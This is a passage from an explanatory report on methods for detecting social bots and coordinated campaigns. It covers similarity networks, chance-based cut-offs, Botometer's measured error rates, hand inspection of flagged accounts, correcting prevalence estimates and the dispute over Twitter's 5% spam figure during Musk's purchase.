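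These results probably overstate how well the method works. Half of the accounts were bots. If only 1% were bots and the error rates were the same as on the Rome set, about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The human accounts also belonged to the people in cresci-2017 who had tweeted about earthquakes, all of whom had answered a question. The test was therefore less likely to include people who only repost, whose strings look most like the bots'.

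Cresci and colleagues also tested whether operators could avoid detection by shuffling their bots' actions. They randomly reordered each bot's string 1,000 times. The shared runs became shorter but stayed clearly longer than those of the human accounts, because the bots mostly repeated one kind of action. Shuffling therefore hides bots poorly, but the result also suggests that the method partly detects a lopsided mix of actions. Two human fans who repost all day and never write anything would also share long runs of reposts (T).

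### Similarity networks

Pacheco and colleagues' method compares whether accounts repost the same things, which digital DNA cannot do. The analyst first picks a trace that independent users would rarely have in common, such as reposts, images or posting times, and drops accounts with too little activity to judge. The program then links each account to the items it used.

Suppose five accounts, V to Z, repost six posts between them:

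| Post | Reposted by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Famous goal | V, W, X, Y, Z | 0.69 |
| Campaign post 1 | V, W, X | 0.98 |
| Campaign post 2 | V, W, X | 0.98 |
| Campaign post 3 | V, W | 1.25 |
| Recipe | Y | 1.79 |
| Bus timetable | Z | 1.79 |

Rare items get more weight, because two accounts both sharing a famous goal is weak evidence that they act together. Each item's weight here is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that reposted the item. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula.

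The program next compares every pair of accounts. When each account reposts an item only once, the similarity of two accounts is

sum of squared weights of shared posts / √(sum for the first account's posts × sum for the second's)

The score is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. V and W score 1.00, and X scores 0.78 with each of them. The other seven pairs share only the goal and score between 0.13 and 0.16. Without the weights, Y and Z would have scored 0.50 with each other. If the analyst keeps only links above 0.5, V, W and X form a cluster, and Y and Z are left out.

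In their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues usually kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links between accounts. Among 2,945 accounts that posted pictures of the Hong Kong protests, they found 315 in three suspicious clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. In tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria, they found one cluster that reposted praise of the group and another that reposted attacks on it.

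Accounts can also be linked by when they post. To look for schemes in which people talk up a cryptocurrency before selling it, Pacheco and colleagues divided two years of posts into 30-minute slots and linked accounts that repeatedly posted in the same ones. Longer slots would have matched more accounts by coincidence, while shorter ones would have missed real matches. The clusters included accounts promoting coins together, but also many posting unrelated advertising.

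Synchronised-repost detection combines the two traces by linking accounts that repost the same item at nearly the same time. According to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), Pacheco's group applied a strict version to the White Helmets campaign, counting only reposts made within ten seconds of the original, which hardly gives a person time to read the post. A newer method, described in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), combines several kinds of action and factors in how often accounts repeat them together. It outperformed earlier methods on several datasets.

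### Choosing a cut-off against chance

A rule that keeps the strongest 1% of links will always keep some, even if every account acts independently. Silva and colleagues instead ask how similar two accounts would be by chance. Imagine a list of every repost, with the account in one column and the post in the other. Shuffling the second column leaves each account as active and each post as popular as before, but removes any reason for particular accounts to match. Silva and colleagues approximate this shuffle with 100,000 random draws for each pair of activity levels, and calculate

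*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + 100,000)

where *b* is the number of draws at least as similar as the real pair. If 400 draws are, *p* is about 0.004, so chance would rarely produce such a match.

Active accounts look more similar by chance than quiet ones do. In hashtag data from a Cuban state operation, the typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 at 500 uses each. Two pairs in this data both had a similarity near 0.74, but the quieter pair had a *p* below 0.01 and the busier one a *p* above 0.9. A fixed cut-off would have treated the suspicious match and the ordinary one alike.

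Silva and colleagues then combined the evidence from reposts, hashtags and links to rank accounts from nine operations that Twitter had attributed to states, alongside ordinary users who discussed similar topics. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It perfectly separated the accounts in a Venezuelan operation from ordinary users, but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts. The method also ignores accounts with little activity, which removed about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts before the test.

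Passing the chance test does not prove coordination, because people with the same interests also share more than chance predicts. Comparing accounts with ordinary users helps tell coordination from shared interests. An earlier study had reported that 13 states coordinated their online operations. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared such operations with users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, and found no significant sign of coordination between states in 197 tests. Accounts from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed suspiciously close to Qatar's, but the test on their reposts gave a *p* of 0.49.

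### Coordination or automation

Fans, activists and newsrooms also act together, so a cluster of similar accounts need not be a botnet. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) compared the 10,782 accounts that reposted most in a collection of 11 million tweets. The large communities supported the main parties and tactical voting. Some of the most tightly coordinated groups were small campaigns, including one against a tax charge on certain loans and another by women who lost out when the state pension age rose.

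Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between an account's coordination and its Botometer score. Botometer's mistakes could hide a relationship, but Twitter's suspensions were not related to coordination either. Pacheco and colleagues compared bot scores in three of their case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. Their largest hashtag cluster on one day in 2018 was 404 accounts posting calls for gun control through an app. Software wrote the posts, but the accounts may well have belonged to people who had signed up for the app.

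Supporters of group methods accept this but argue that automation is the wrong target. Paid trolls, like bots, can mislead voters, and *Social Bots* describes bots as merely a cheap way to run a coordinated campaign. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) considers coordination a problem when it is deceptive, for instance when one operator runs accounts that pose as independent people.

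Looking for groups that act together helps a platform that wants to stop a campaign, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to count bots. It also requires proof of deception, and similar behaviour is weak evidence of that. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on the daily networks of ten state campaigns and four legitimate groups, including British MPs, members of the US Congress and academics. Its F1 was 0.98 on new activity by groups in its training data. On other groups its F1 fell to 0.71, mainly because it flagged more legitimate activity.

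### Evidence beyond timing

Analysts therefore look for signs that a shared interest would not explain. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.07 million accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but whose posts X classified as Japanese. They first removed emoji, links, mentions and spaces, since spammers vary these to disguise a repeated message. The most common message then appeared in 65.6 million posts. Before the cleaning, only 2,327 of those posts matched exactly.

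One study counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. It counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. Of the accounts studied, 734,173, or 69%, met this definition. The exact cut-off made little difference, because most accounts posted either almost entirely coordinated texts or almost none. A cut-off of 30% would have given 72%, and one of 70% would have given 67%.

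Other evidence supported the result. The typical coordinated account was active for less than two days, compared with ten months for the other Chinese-language accounts, and each coordinated account was typically created 8.9 seconds after the last. X later suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts and 22% of a sample of the others. X does not publish its reasons, so the suspensions are not proof, but a difference this large would be hard to explain if the method were mostly finding ordinary users. Only 0.038% of the posts were political. The largest categories were meaningless fragments, everyday chat and offers of money.

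Coordination is harder to detect on TikTok, because the platform encourages people to copy one another. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) reports that the larger networks it found came from similarities that TikTok promotes, and that its method probably picked up many people who were not coordinating. Luceri and colleagues examined 793,000 videos about the 2024 US presidential election and inspected each cluster by hand. One cluster contained 68 accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same order. Their usernames all began with the same candidate's name, their videos carried the same watermark, and they posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. This is strong evidence that the accounts were centrally directed, but it does not show who directed them or how much of the posting was automated.

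Luceri and colleagues found no convincing evidence that anyone was coordinating the users in one of their clusters. These users often posted political videos in reply to commenters, defending the same side and using some of the same hashtags. But they did not post at the same times, and their biographies, profile pictures, links and scripts had little in common.

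## Error rates on real accounts

Most of the tests described so far used accounts that researchers had collected to train or compare detectors. Measuring how often a detector is wrong in ordinary use requires running it on accounts whose owners are known for certain, or inspecting the accounts it flags in a real study. Nearly all such checks have tested Botometer, because so many published counts of Twitter bots relied on it.

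### Daily scores for three months

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser deliberately picked easy cases. Their humans were 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. Their bots were 27 accounts that posted in German and 928 others, many of them from Botwiki, a website that collects creative bots. Most of these bots were openly identified as automated in their profiles. The researchers also included 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled and used for training. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, a script collected every account's Botometer version 3 score at midnight each day.

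They averaged each account's scores and calculated the AUC.

| Accounts compared | AUC, score for any language | AUC, English score |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and mainly English bots | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Botometer's own training accounts | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All 4,134 accounts | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| German politicians and mainly English bots | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.68 |

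The same 928 bots appear in the first and fourth rows, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Botometer gave German members of parliament more bot-like scores than it gave members of Congress. The last row is less certain because it includes only 27 bots. Language problems also extend beyond German. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* cites a 2025 analysis in which detectors trained on English data performed unevenly on other language groups.

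AUC does not account for how rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also sampled 100,000 accounts from their collection with replacement, setting the share of bots at 15%. They applied the threshold of 0.76 that Keller and Klinger had used for German parties' followers. Precision was 0.59 and recall 0.20. For German politicians and the mainly English bots, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.10, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts belonged to elected politicians and nine in ten bots were not flagged.

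These figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%. Botometer flagged 20% of the 15,000 bots, or 3,000. Those were 59% of the accounts it flagged, so it also flagged about 2,085 of the 85,000 humans. If only 2% of accounts in a sample of the same size were bots, the detector would flag 400 bots and about 2,400 humans, and precision would fall to 14%. With the error rates for the German politicians, including 5.6% of humans flagged, precision would be under 4%.

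Botometer's automation probability, which corrects for the rarity of bots, hardly helped. At the 0.25 cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used, precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.29.

These low recall figures may be out of date. In the 2022 test that Ferrara reproduces, Botometer identified 96% of Botwiki bots at a threshold of 0.8. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier results unless Botometer had since been trained to recognise that kind of bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 did better overall, but they expected the problems with other languages and with changes over time to remain.

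Over the three months, 27.2% of the mainly English bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 22.2% of the German bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. A burst of activity could change an account's score. These figures include accounts that crossed the threshold on only one day in 90, so they are higher than a typical day-to-day comparison would give. Even so, two researchers who scored the same bots in different weeks could publish different lists.

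### Lists of known humans and known bots

Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on several lists of people whose identity nobody disputes and on two lists of bots, using the common threshold of 0.5.

| List | Date | Share flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |
| Staff of UN Women | May 2019 | 21.9% |
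| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Female directors | May 2019 | 14% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Known bots, from *New Scientist* | May 2019 | 64% |
| Known bots, from Botwiki | May 2019 | 39.3% |

Some of the lists are too short to give a precise rate. *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an earlier article by the same pair in Tagesspiegel Background, reported that 7 of 68 Nobel laureates were flagged as bots, which is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 20%. It also reported that 60 of 515 German members of parliament were flagged, or 12%.

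The drop for Congress is suspicious. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that Botometer's makers had added the members' accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Version 3, released between the two tests, may have been more accurate in general, but that should have helped other politicians too, and in 2019 Botometer still flagged one in eight members of the German parliament as bots.

Cresci and colleagues consider such lists a poor test, because social media teams usually run public figures' accounts, which therefore do not represent ordinary users. This objection is reasonable for members of Congress and for @POTUS, the US president's account, which scored 3.2 out of 5 in January 2021. It applies less to news agency staff, many of whom presumably tweet for themselves. Tests on prominent people do not give the error rate for a whole platform, and neither do tests on Botwiki's bots, which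 were not built to pass as voters.

### Inspecting the accounts that studies counted as bots

A more direct test is to inspect the accounts a study flagged as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil found that most researchers would not share their lists. Keller and Klinger, who had reported that bots made up 9.9% of German parties' followers during the 2017 election campaign, could not supply any credible examples. So Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019. Using the same threshold of 0.76, they classified 270,572 of 521,991 accounts (51.8%) as bots.

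Researchers sorted the flagged accounts by score and picked every 2,500th, which gave a sample of 109. They read each account's posts and conversations, checked for odd posting times and unusual apps, and judged that none of the 109 was a bot.

Many of the high scores seem to come from inactivity. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once. One belonged to a CDU follower who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got nearly the maximum score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had earlier inspected 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and also found that most had hardly tweeted in the period. Only one showed any automation, which copied her Facebook posts to Twitter.

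The other list came from Dunn and colleagues, who did share their data from a study of whether bots exposed US users to criticism of vaccines. It included only accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, so it had no silent accounts. Botometer had scored 5.1 million accounts and put 197,971 of them above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th of these, or 132 accounts. Eleven had since disappeared, and 116 of the remaining 121 showed no sign of automation. These included a trauma surgeon at a US veterans' hospital, a medical student in Rwanda and the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. At least two were people listed because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a dog, which contained the word "vaccinations". The other five accounts were partly or wholly automated, but none was spreading criticism of vaccines.

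If 116 in 121 flagged accounts were human, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 people out of 5.1 million, a false positive rate of 3.7%. The same tool had flagged more than half of the party followers, nearly all of whom were people as far as anyone could tell. A false positive rate measured on one group of accounts therefore cannot be applied to another. The vaccine study also shows that a tool with a low false positive rate can still produce a list of bots made up almost entirely of people.

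Other researchers who checked the accounts they had flagged found much the same. Gallwitz and Kreil describe two examples, a study of the mask debate by He and colleagues and a study of opinions about COVID-19 vaccines by Poddar and colleagues. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who spread fake news on Twitter, checked every account that scored above 0.4.

| Accounts | Threshold | Flagged accounts inspected | Judged automated |
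|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 0.76 | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017–2019 | 0.5 | 121 | 5 |
| Mask debate | Not given | 29 | 0 |
| COVID-19 vaccine opinions | 0.5 | 68 | 1 |
| People who spread fake news in French | 0.4 | 272 | 11 suspected |
| Politicians | 0.76 | 27 | 1 |

The total is 18 in 626, or about 3%. This is only a rough guide because the checks used different versions, thresholds and judges, but no single row reaches 5%. Among these studies, only He and colleagues also inspected accounts that Botometer had classified as human. They labelled 500 random accounts and found no bots, whether Botometer had flagged the accounts or not.

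### Whether the best guess is zero

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude from their 109 accounts that the best guess for the number of bots following German parties is zero, rather than the 83,000 that Keller and Klinger's percentage implies. Their sample is too small to show that the number is zero. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts were bots, a random sample of 109 would still contain none about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, there could have been up to about 7,300 bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts. That is still a small fraction of 83,000, so their case against the published number holds.

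They also inspected none of the 251,419 accounts that scored below the threshold. They assume that Botometer does no worse on these followers than a random number generator, so the unflagged accounts would contain no larger a share of bots than the flagged ones. Their own figures make this assumption doubtful. About 67% of the party followers scored above 0.5, compared with 64% of the *New Scientist* bots and 39% of the Botwiki bots. A bot of either kind that followed a German party would therefore have been less likely to be flagged than an ordinary follower. If the highest scores went mostly to people who tweeted once and left, active bots may have scored below the threshold.

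Reading an account can also fail to show whether it is a bot. The bots most likely to follow a political party are fake followers, which rarely post. An account with one old tweet could belong to someone who briefly tried Twitter or to a firm that sells followers, and the tweet won't show which. This problem affects at least a fifth of the 109 but hardly affects the vaccine sample, where Gallwitz and Kreil traced many of the owners through employers' websites, LinkedIn and photographs.

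So the evidence that most flagged accounts were human is strong, while the evidence that there were no bots is weak.

### What the reply answers

One objection from Cresci and colleagues, two of whom helped build Botometer, is that an evaluator must use the detector's own definition of a bot. Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, so an evaluator who labels them human inflates its false positive rate.

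Counting cyborgs as bots would change these results little. Gallwitz and Kreil reported the automated accounts in the vaccine sample separately, so the 116 false positives there had no automation under either definition. Among the party followers, they describe eight accounts that had posted through a game or with another site's share button. If all eight were cyborgs, 101 of the 109 would still be false positives. Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil ignored suspended accounts. Counting all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample as bots would raise precision from 4% to 12%, so most of the flagged accounts would still be false positives.

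Cresci and colleagues' complaint about the missing labelling rules is fairer, although Gallwitz and Kreil did publish a comment on every account. Cresci and colleagues want several annotators to work independently from a shared rubric. They are also right that Gallwitz and Kreil call social bot research "fundamentally flawed" after testing only one detector, which gives no evidence about methods that look for groups. They add that platforms have removed accounts after researchers identified them as malicious bots. These removals show that researchers can find real bots, but they do not validate any published percentage.

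Newer evidence suggests Botometer's scores did carry some information. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) used logs shared by Botometer's makers to study 834,749 accounts that the public had looked up between September 2020 and June 2023. In August 2026, Elmas checked whether 5,000 of them still existed. The estimated suspension rate broadly rose with the score, from 6.5% in the lowest score range to a peak of 23.3%.

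This is some evidence that the tool did better than chance, at least on accounts that somebody already found suspicious. It is far from enough to show that a high score meant an account was a bot. Even in the score range with the highest suspension rate, more than three in four accounts were not suspended, and accounts can be suspended for reasons other than automation.

### When tools disagree

A researcher might trust a result more if two detectors flag the same accounts. Martini, Samula, Keller and Klinger (2021) compared three methods of detecting bots in five political debates. Cresci and colleagues cite the comparison as a warning about inconsistent classifications, and *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) cites it as evidence that methods can give markedly different results. Keller and Klinger also wrote the German party study.

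Beatson, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Automation on Twitter*, tried two methods of detecting bots on 1.2 million tweets from the campaign for a second Brexit referendum. The first selected the 324 accounts that met at least five of seven fixed criteria, such as more than 72 tweets a day, over 90% retweets or a default profile picture. For the second, they looked for unusual patterns and noticed a burst of new accounts in January 2019, just as the hashtag became busy, which led them to 290 very active accounts. Only 55 accounts appeared in both groups, and none of the 50 busiest accounts in one group were among the 50 busiest in the other.

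Twitter later suspended 17% of the accounts found with the fixed criteria and 38% of those found in the investigation. Botometer gave a score above 4.5 out of 5 to 31 accounts in the first group and 42 in the second. When Beatson and colleagues required accounts to meet six of the seven criteria, 16 accounts remained, and none scored above 4.5.

Two tools can classify similar shares of accounts as bots while disagreeing about which accounts are bots. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) ran Botometer and another tool, Bot Sentinel, on 2,661 accounts. Botometer classified 25.29% as bots and Bot Sentinel 26.53%, and the paper treats the similar shares as support for its estimate. The tools gave the same answer on 61.93% of accounts, but two tools that flagged those shares at random would agree on 61.6%. They flagged about 183 accounts in common, compared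 with about 179 expected by chance.

The paper attributes the mismatch to Bot Sentinel looking for inappropriate behaviour, a much broader target than automation. That is probably correct, but it also means that Bot Sentinel could not confirm Botometer's figure. The comparison in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) has a similar weakness. Botometer scored 595 of 1,414 suspected accounts above 2.5 out of 5, while the tool DeBot marked only 7 of 1,850. However, DeBot only reported whether it had caught an account before.

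Findings differ on how often Botometer and Tweetbotornot flag the same accounts. According to Ferrara's survey, one group found very little overlap between the bots the two tools flagged in political data, while a later comparison on labelled datasets found that most were the same. Labelled datasets tend to contain bots that are easy to recognise, so the tools may agree mainly on those.

Chatbots have not yet been proven able to replace other detection methods. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* tested four language models on accounts from TwiBot-20 without training them on the task. Their accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.67. The best, a Mistral model that had seen four examples, had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.62. Hays and colleagues had reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the same dataset by checking only whether an account was verified.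 The four models were open models far weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so the result may already be out of date. Nobody can yet properly measure error rates on bots whose posts are written by language models. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports that, as of June 2026, no public collection of confirmed accounts of that kind had labels assigned by hand.

### How to check a detector's results

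A researcher who wants to report bots in a new set of accounts can measure the detector's errors on those accounts, which takes some days of reading. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend this, as do Cresci and colleagues.

The researcher should start by writing a rubric and finalize it before anyone sees a score. The rubric should use the detector's definition of a bot and record automation (none, partial or full) separately from deception and harm. It should specify which evidence counts and allow "cannot tell" for accounts with too little to read. The researcher should save each account's profile and posts when collecting it, because some accounts later disappear, as 11 of the 132 in the vaccine sample did.

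The researcher then chooses which accounts to inspect. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 accounts, and the researcher inspects a random 200 of the flagged accounts and a random 400 of the others.

| Group | Accounts | Inspected | Bots found | Estimated bots in the group (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 | 150 (120 to 180) |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 400 | 4 | 95 (26 to 240) |

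Precision is about 30%, and a sample of 200 accounts is enough to estimate it reasonably well. Recall is about 61% (150 of 245), but the number of missed bots is so uncertain that recall could be anywhere from 38% to 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accounts that the detector passed as human, which most of the checks above left out. Even if the researcher had found no bots among the 400 sampled, there could still be about 70 among the 9,500. If the accounts are mixed, the sample should also cover each language and topic separately, since an average could hide that a detector works in English but fails in German.

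At least two people should label every account independently, without knowing its score or which group it came from, because someone who knows that the detector flagged an account will find reasons to agree. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser suggest reporting Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, allows for agreement by chance. A third person can settle disagreements. Labellers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If they wrongly called 2% of the humans there bots, they would add about eight false bots to the four real ones, so every supposed bot in that group should be checked again, more carefully.

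For Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), a third party labelled 206 accounts, and a threshold near 0.43 classified them most accurately. A threshold chosen to fit one sample will usually do a little worse on other accounts, and measuring how much worse requires a second labelled sample.

The researcher can then score the accounts again a few weeks later, repeat the analysis at other thresholds, and publish the account IDs with the labels and the rubric. Gallwitz and Kreil could check the vaccine study only because Dunn and colleagues shared their list of accounts.

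## Estimating how many bots a platform has

Advertisers, journalists and courts usually want to know what share of all accounts are bots. The most common method is to run a detector on a collection of accounts, pick a threshold and report the share that score above it. This gives a poor estimate even when the detector works fairly well.

### Why counting flagged accounts is circular

Gallwitz and Kreil call the method circular. Their argument starts from the rule that keeps a classifier's mistakes to a minimum, under which an account with features *x* counts as a bot if

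*p* × P(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | human)

Here *p* is the prevalence of bots, and the other two terms are how common those features are among bots and among humans. Suppose an account's features are four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, the left side is four times the right, so the account counts as a bot. If 15% are bots, the left side is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and the right side is 0.85, so the same account counts as human. The best threshold therefore depends on the prevalence, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

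A researcher who picks a threshold in effect assumes a prevalence, since one who expects many bots can choose a low threshold and will find many. Among the followers of German parties, lowering Botometer's threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of accounts classified as bots from 51.8% to 67%. Botometer's automation probability assumes a prevalence of 15%, which is also circular because the figure comes from the 2017 study in which Varol and colleagues ran an earlier version of the same tool. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Varol and colleagues did not verify the results by hand.

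Gallwitz and Kreil see little hope that Botometer or similar tools could be of any value for estimating prevalence, but their argument doesn't support going that far. It shows only that the share of accounts a detector flags can't be taken as the prevalence. A researcher who knows how often the detector flags humans and misses bots can correct that share at any threshold, without guessing the prevalence first.

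### Correcting the count

The accounts a detector flags are the bots it catches plus the humans it wrongly flags. With *q* for the flagged share, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test collection, with 15% bots and a threshold of 0.76, works as an example. Botometer flagged 5.1% of the accounts, with a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 2.45%. The formula gives 2.65 / 17.55, or 15%, while the raw count was only a third of the true share. This is the best possible case, because the error rates come from the very accounts in the count. Small mistakes in the false positive rate change the answer a lot:

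| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 2.45% | 15% |
| 4% | 7% |
| 6% | Below zero |

Measuring the false positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,700 accounts known to belong to people. Even then, the estimated share of bots could be anywhere from 13% to 17%.

Berry, Sirianni and colleagues tested the same correction in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018), using simulated networks where a minority made up 20% of members. With a classifier that mislabelled 20% of each group, the estimated minority share was around 30%, and the correction removed this error on average. The corrected estimates varied more from sample to sample, and the variation grew quickly once recall fell below 0.8. This happens because the correction divides by *r* − *f*, which in the Botometer example multiplies any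 random error in the flagged share by 5.7.

The correction also failed when Berry and colleagues collected accounts by snowball sampling, which follows links outwards from a few starting points. This method over-represents some kinds of account, and correcting the detector's mistakes cannot fix that.

The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in the new population as in the one where they were measured. For followers of German parties, a researcher might reasonably borrow Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's rates for German politicians and mainly English bots, a recall of 10% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. The formula then gives 98% bots for the 9.9% of followers that Keller and Klinger flagged, and an impossible 1,050% for the 51.8% that Gallwitz and Kreil flagged.

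Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare this assumption with another, that accounts with a given score always have the same chance of being bots. Suppose the detector in the example flags 5.1% of accounts in January and 8% in June. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, prevalence rose from 15% to 32%. If instead 59% of flagged accounts and 12.6% of the others are still bots, prevalence rose only to 16%. These data are not enough to tell whether the share of bots doubled or barely changed.

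Wu and Resnick associate constant error rates with cases where the true category shapes the evidence, as when a buyer decides whether to recommend a product and then writes the review. Bots seem to fit this, since the software gives the account its habits. But error rates would stay constant only if the June bots behaved like the January ones, and Echeverría and colleagues found that recall can differ a lot between groups of bots. Labelling some of the June accounts would avoid the choice. Wu and Resnick point out that these need not be a simple random sample, because a researcher can label extra accounts from rare score ranges, where each label is more informative, and then weight the results to match each range's true share of accounts.

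### Reviewing a random sample by hand

A researcher can also do without the detector by drawing accounts at random from the whole population, having people judge each one and reporting the share they call bots. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of accounts reviewed. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so 9,000 accounts are as informative about 200 million users as about 2 million. The next table gives the 95% range when reviewers judge 5% of the sample to be bots.

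| Accounts reviewed | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 9,000 | 4.6% to 5.5% |

Such a range accounts only for sampling error. If reviewers miss half of the bots and never mistake a person for a bot, they will estimate a true share of 10% as 5%, however many accounts they read. Reviewers are likely to miss bots that write like people and fake followers that write nothing. Outsiders also can't draw a random sample of everyone who logs in, or see how an account registered and what contact details it gave, because only the platform has that information.

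### Twitter's 5% and Musk's 10%

Twitter used this method, and in 2022 its estimate became part of a legal fight over a $44 billion sale. Its annual report estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that logged in on a given day through the website, an app that can show advertisements or a paid product. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company on 25 April, and on 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he saw support for the 5% figure.

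Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, answered that outsiders could not make the estimate because it required private data. *Elon Musk just responded to the Twitter CEO with a poop emoji* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reports that Musk replied with the emoji, then asked how advertisers could know what they were getting for their money.

On 15 June the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Twitter to disclose how it calculated the figure, including its judgements and assumptions. It also asked about an error that had inflated the count of daily users for three years. Twitter (2022) replied that the error came from a feature for linking accounts and had inflated the count by less than 1% in each quarter it could recalculate.

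According to Twitter's letter, people reviewed thousands of accounts every quarter, drawn at random from the daily users. Several trained reviewers judged each account independently, using private data as well as public posts. An account counted as false or spam if it broke at least one of Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.

WABE's *SEC questions Twitter on how it counts fake accounts* notes that such questions can be routine. Duffy's *Twitter was questioned by U.S. SEC over bots, user numbers in June* reports that the SEC closed its review on 27 July and reminded the company that it was responsible for the accuracy of its disclosures. Closing the review did not confirm the 5% figure.

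By then Musk had tried to cancel the purchase and Twitter had sued to enforce it. His counterclaim criticized the review for covering only 100 accounts a day and having no standard that the executives could explain. Twitter (2022) replied in court that the daily samples added up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter, which was enough, and the table above supports this. Musk's objection to the standard was stronger, because sampling theory does not show whether reviewers judge accounts correctly, and outsiders could not check their work.

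Musk's side suggested sending users a challenge such as a CAPTCHA instead. This would have tested for automation, but a person who spams by hand would pass, and the owner of a harmless automated feed might never see the message.

Musk's side also objected that Twitter's quarterly average of daily users included accounts it had since suspended. According to the counterclaim, Twitter suspended more than 14 million accounts in the first quarter of 2022 that had counted as daily users that quarter. Twitter answered that it counted each account only on the days before its suspension, so these accounts added fewer than 1 million to the average of 229 million. If both figures are right, the suspended accounts counted as daily users on an average of about six days or fewer. Twitter added that these accounts could still be sampled for review while they were active.

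For its own estimate, Musk's team ran Botometer on accounts that had publicly tweeted or liked something in the first week of July. It concluded that a third of these accounts might be false or spam. About 70% of daily users do nothing publicly, and the team assumed that all of them were genuine. Its "floor" for all daily users was therefore a third of the remaining 30%, or 10%.

Twitter had several answers:

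- The data included many accounts that did not count as daily users.
- Botometer looks for automation, while Twitter's rules allow helpful bots such as earthquake feeds.
- Musk had not disclosed his threshold.
- Botometer had rated Musk's own account 4 out of 5, a likely bot.

The missing threshold matters more than the last point. Even at the strict threshold of 0.76, Botometer had flagged more than half of German party followers, nearly all of them apparently people, so it could flag a third of visible accounts even if very few were bots. If the true share were a tenth, the same calculation would give a minimum of 3%, well below Twitter's figure. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* quotes a leading bot researcher as saying that Musk's numbers did not "mean anything".

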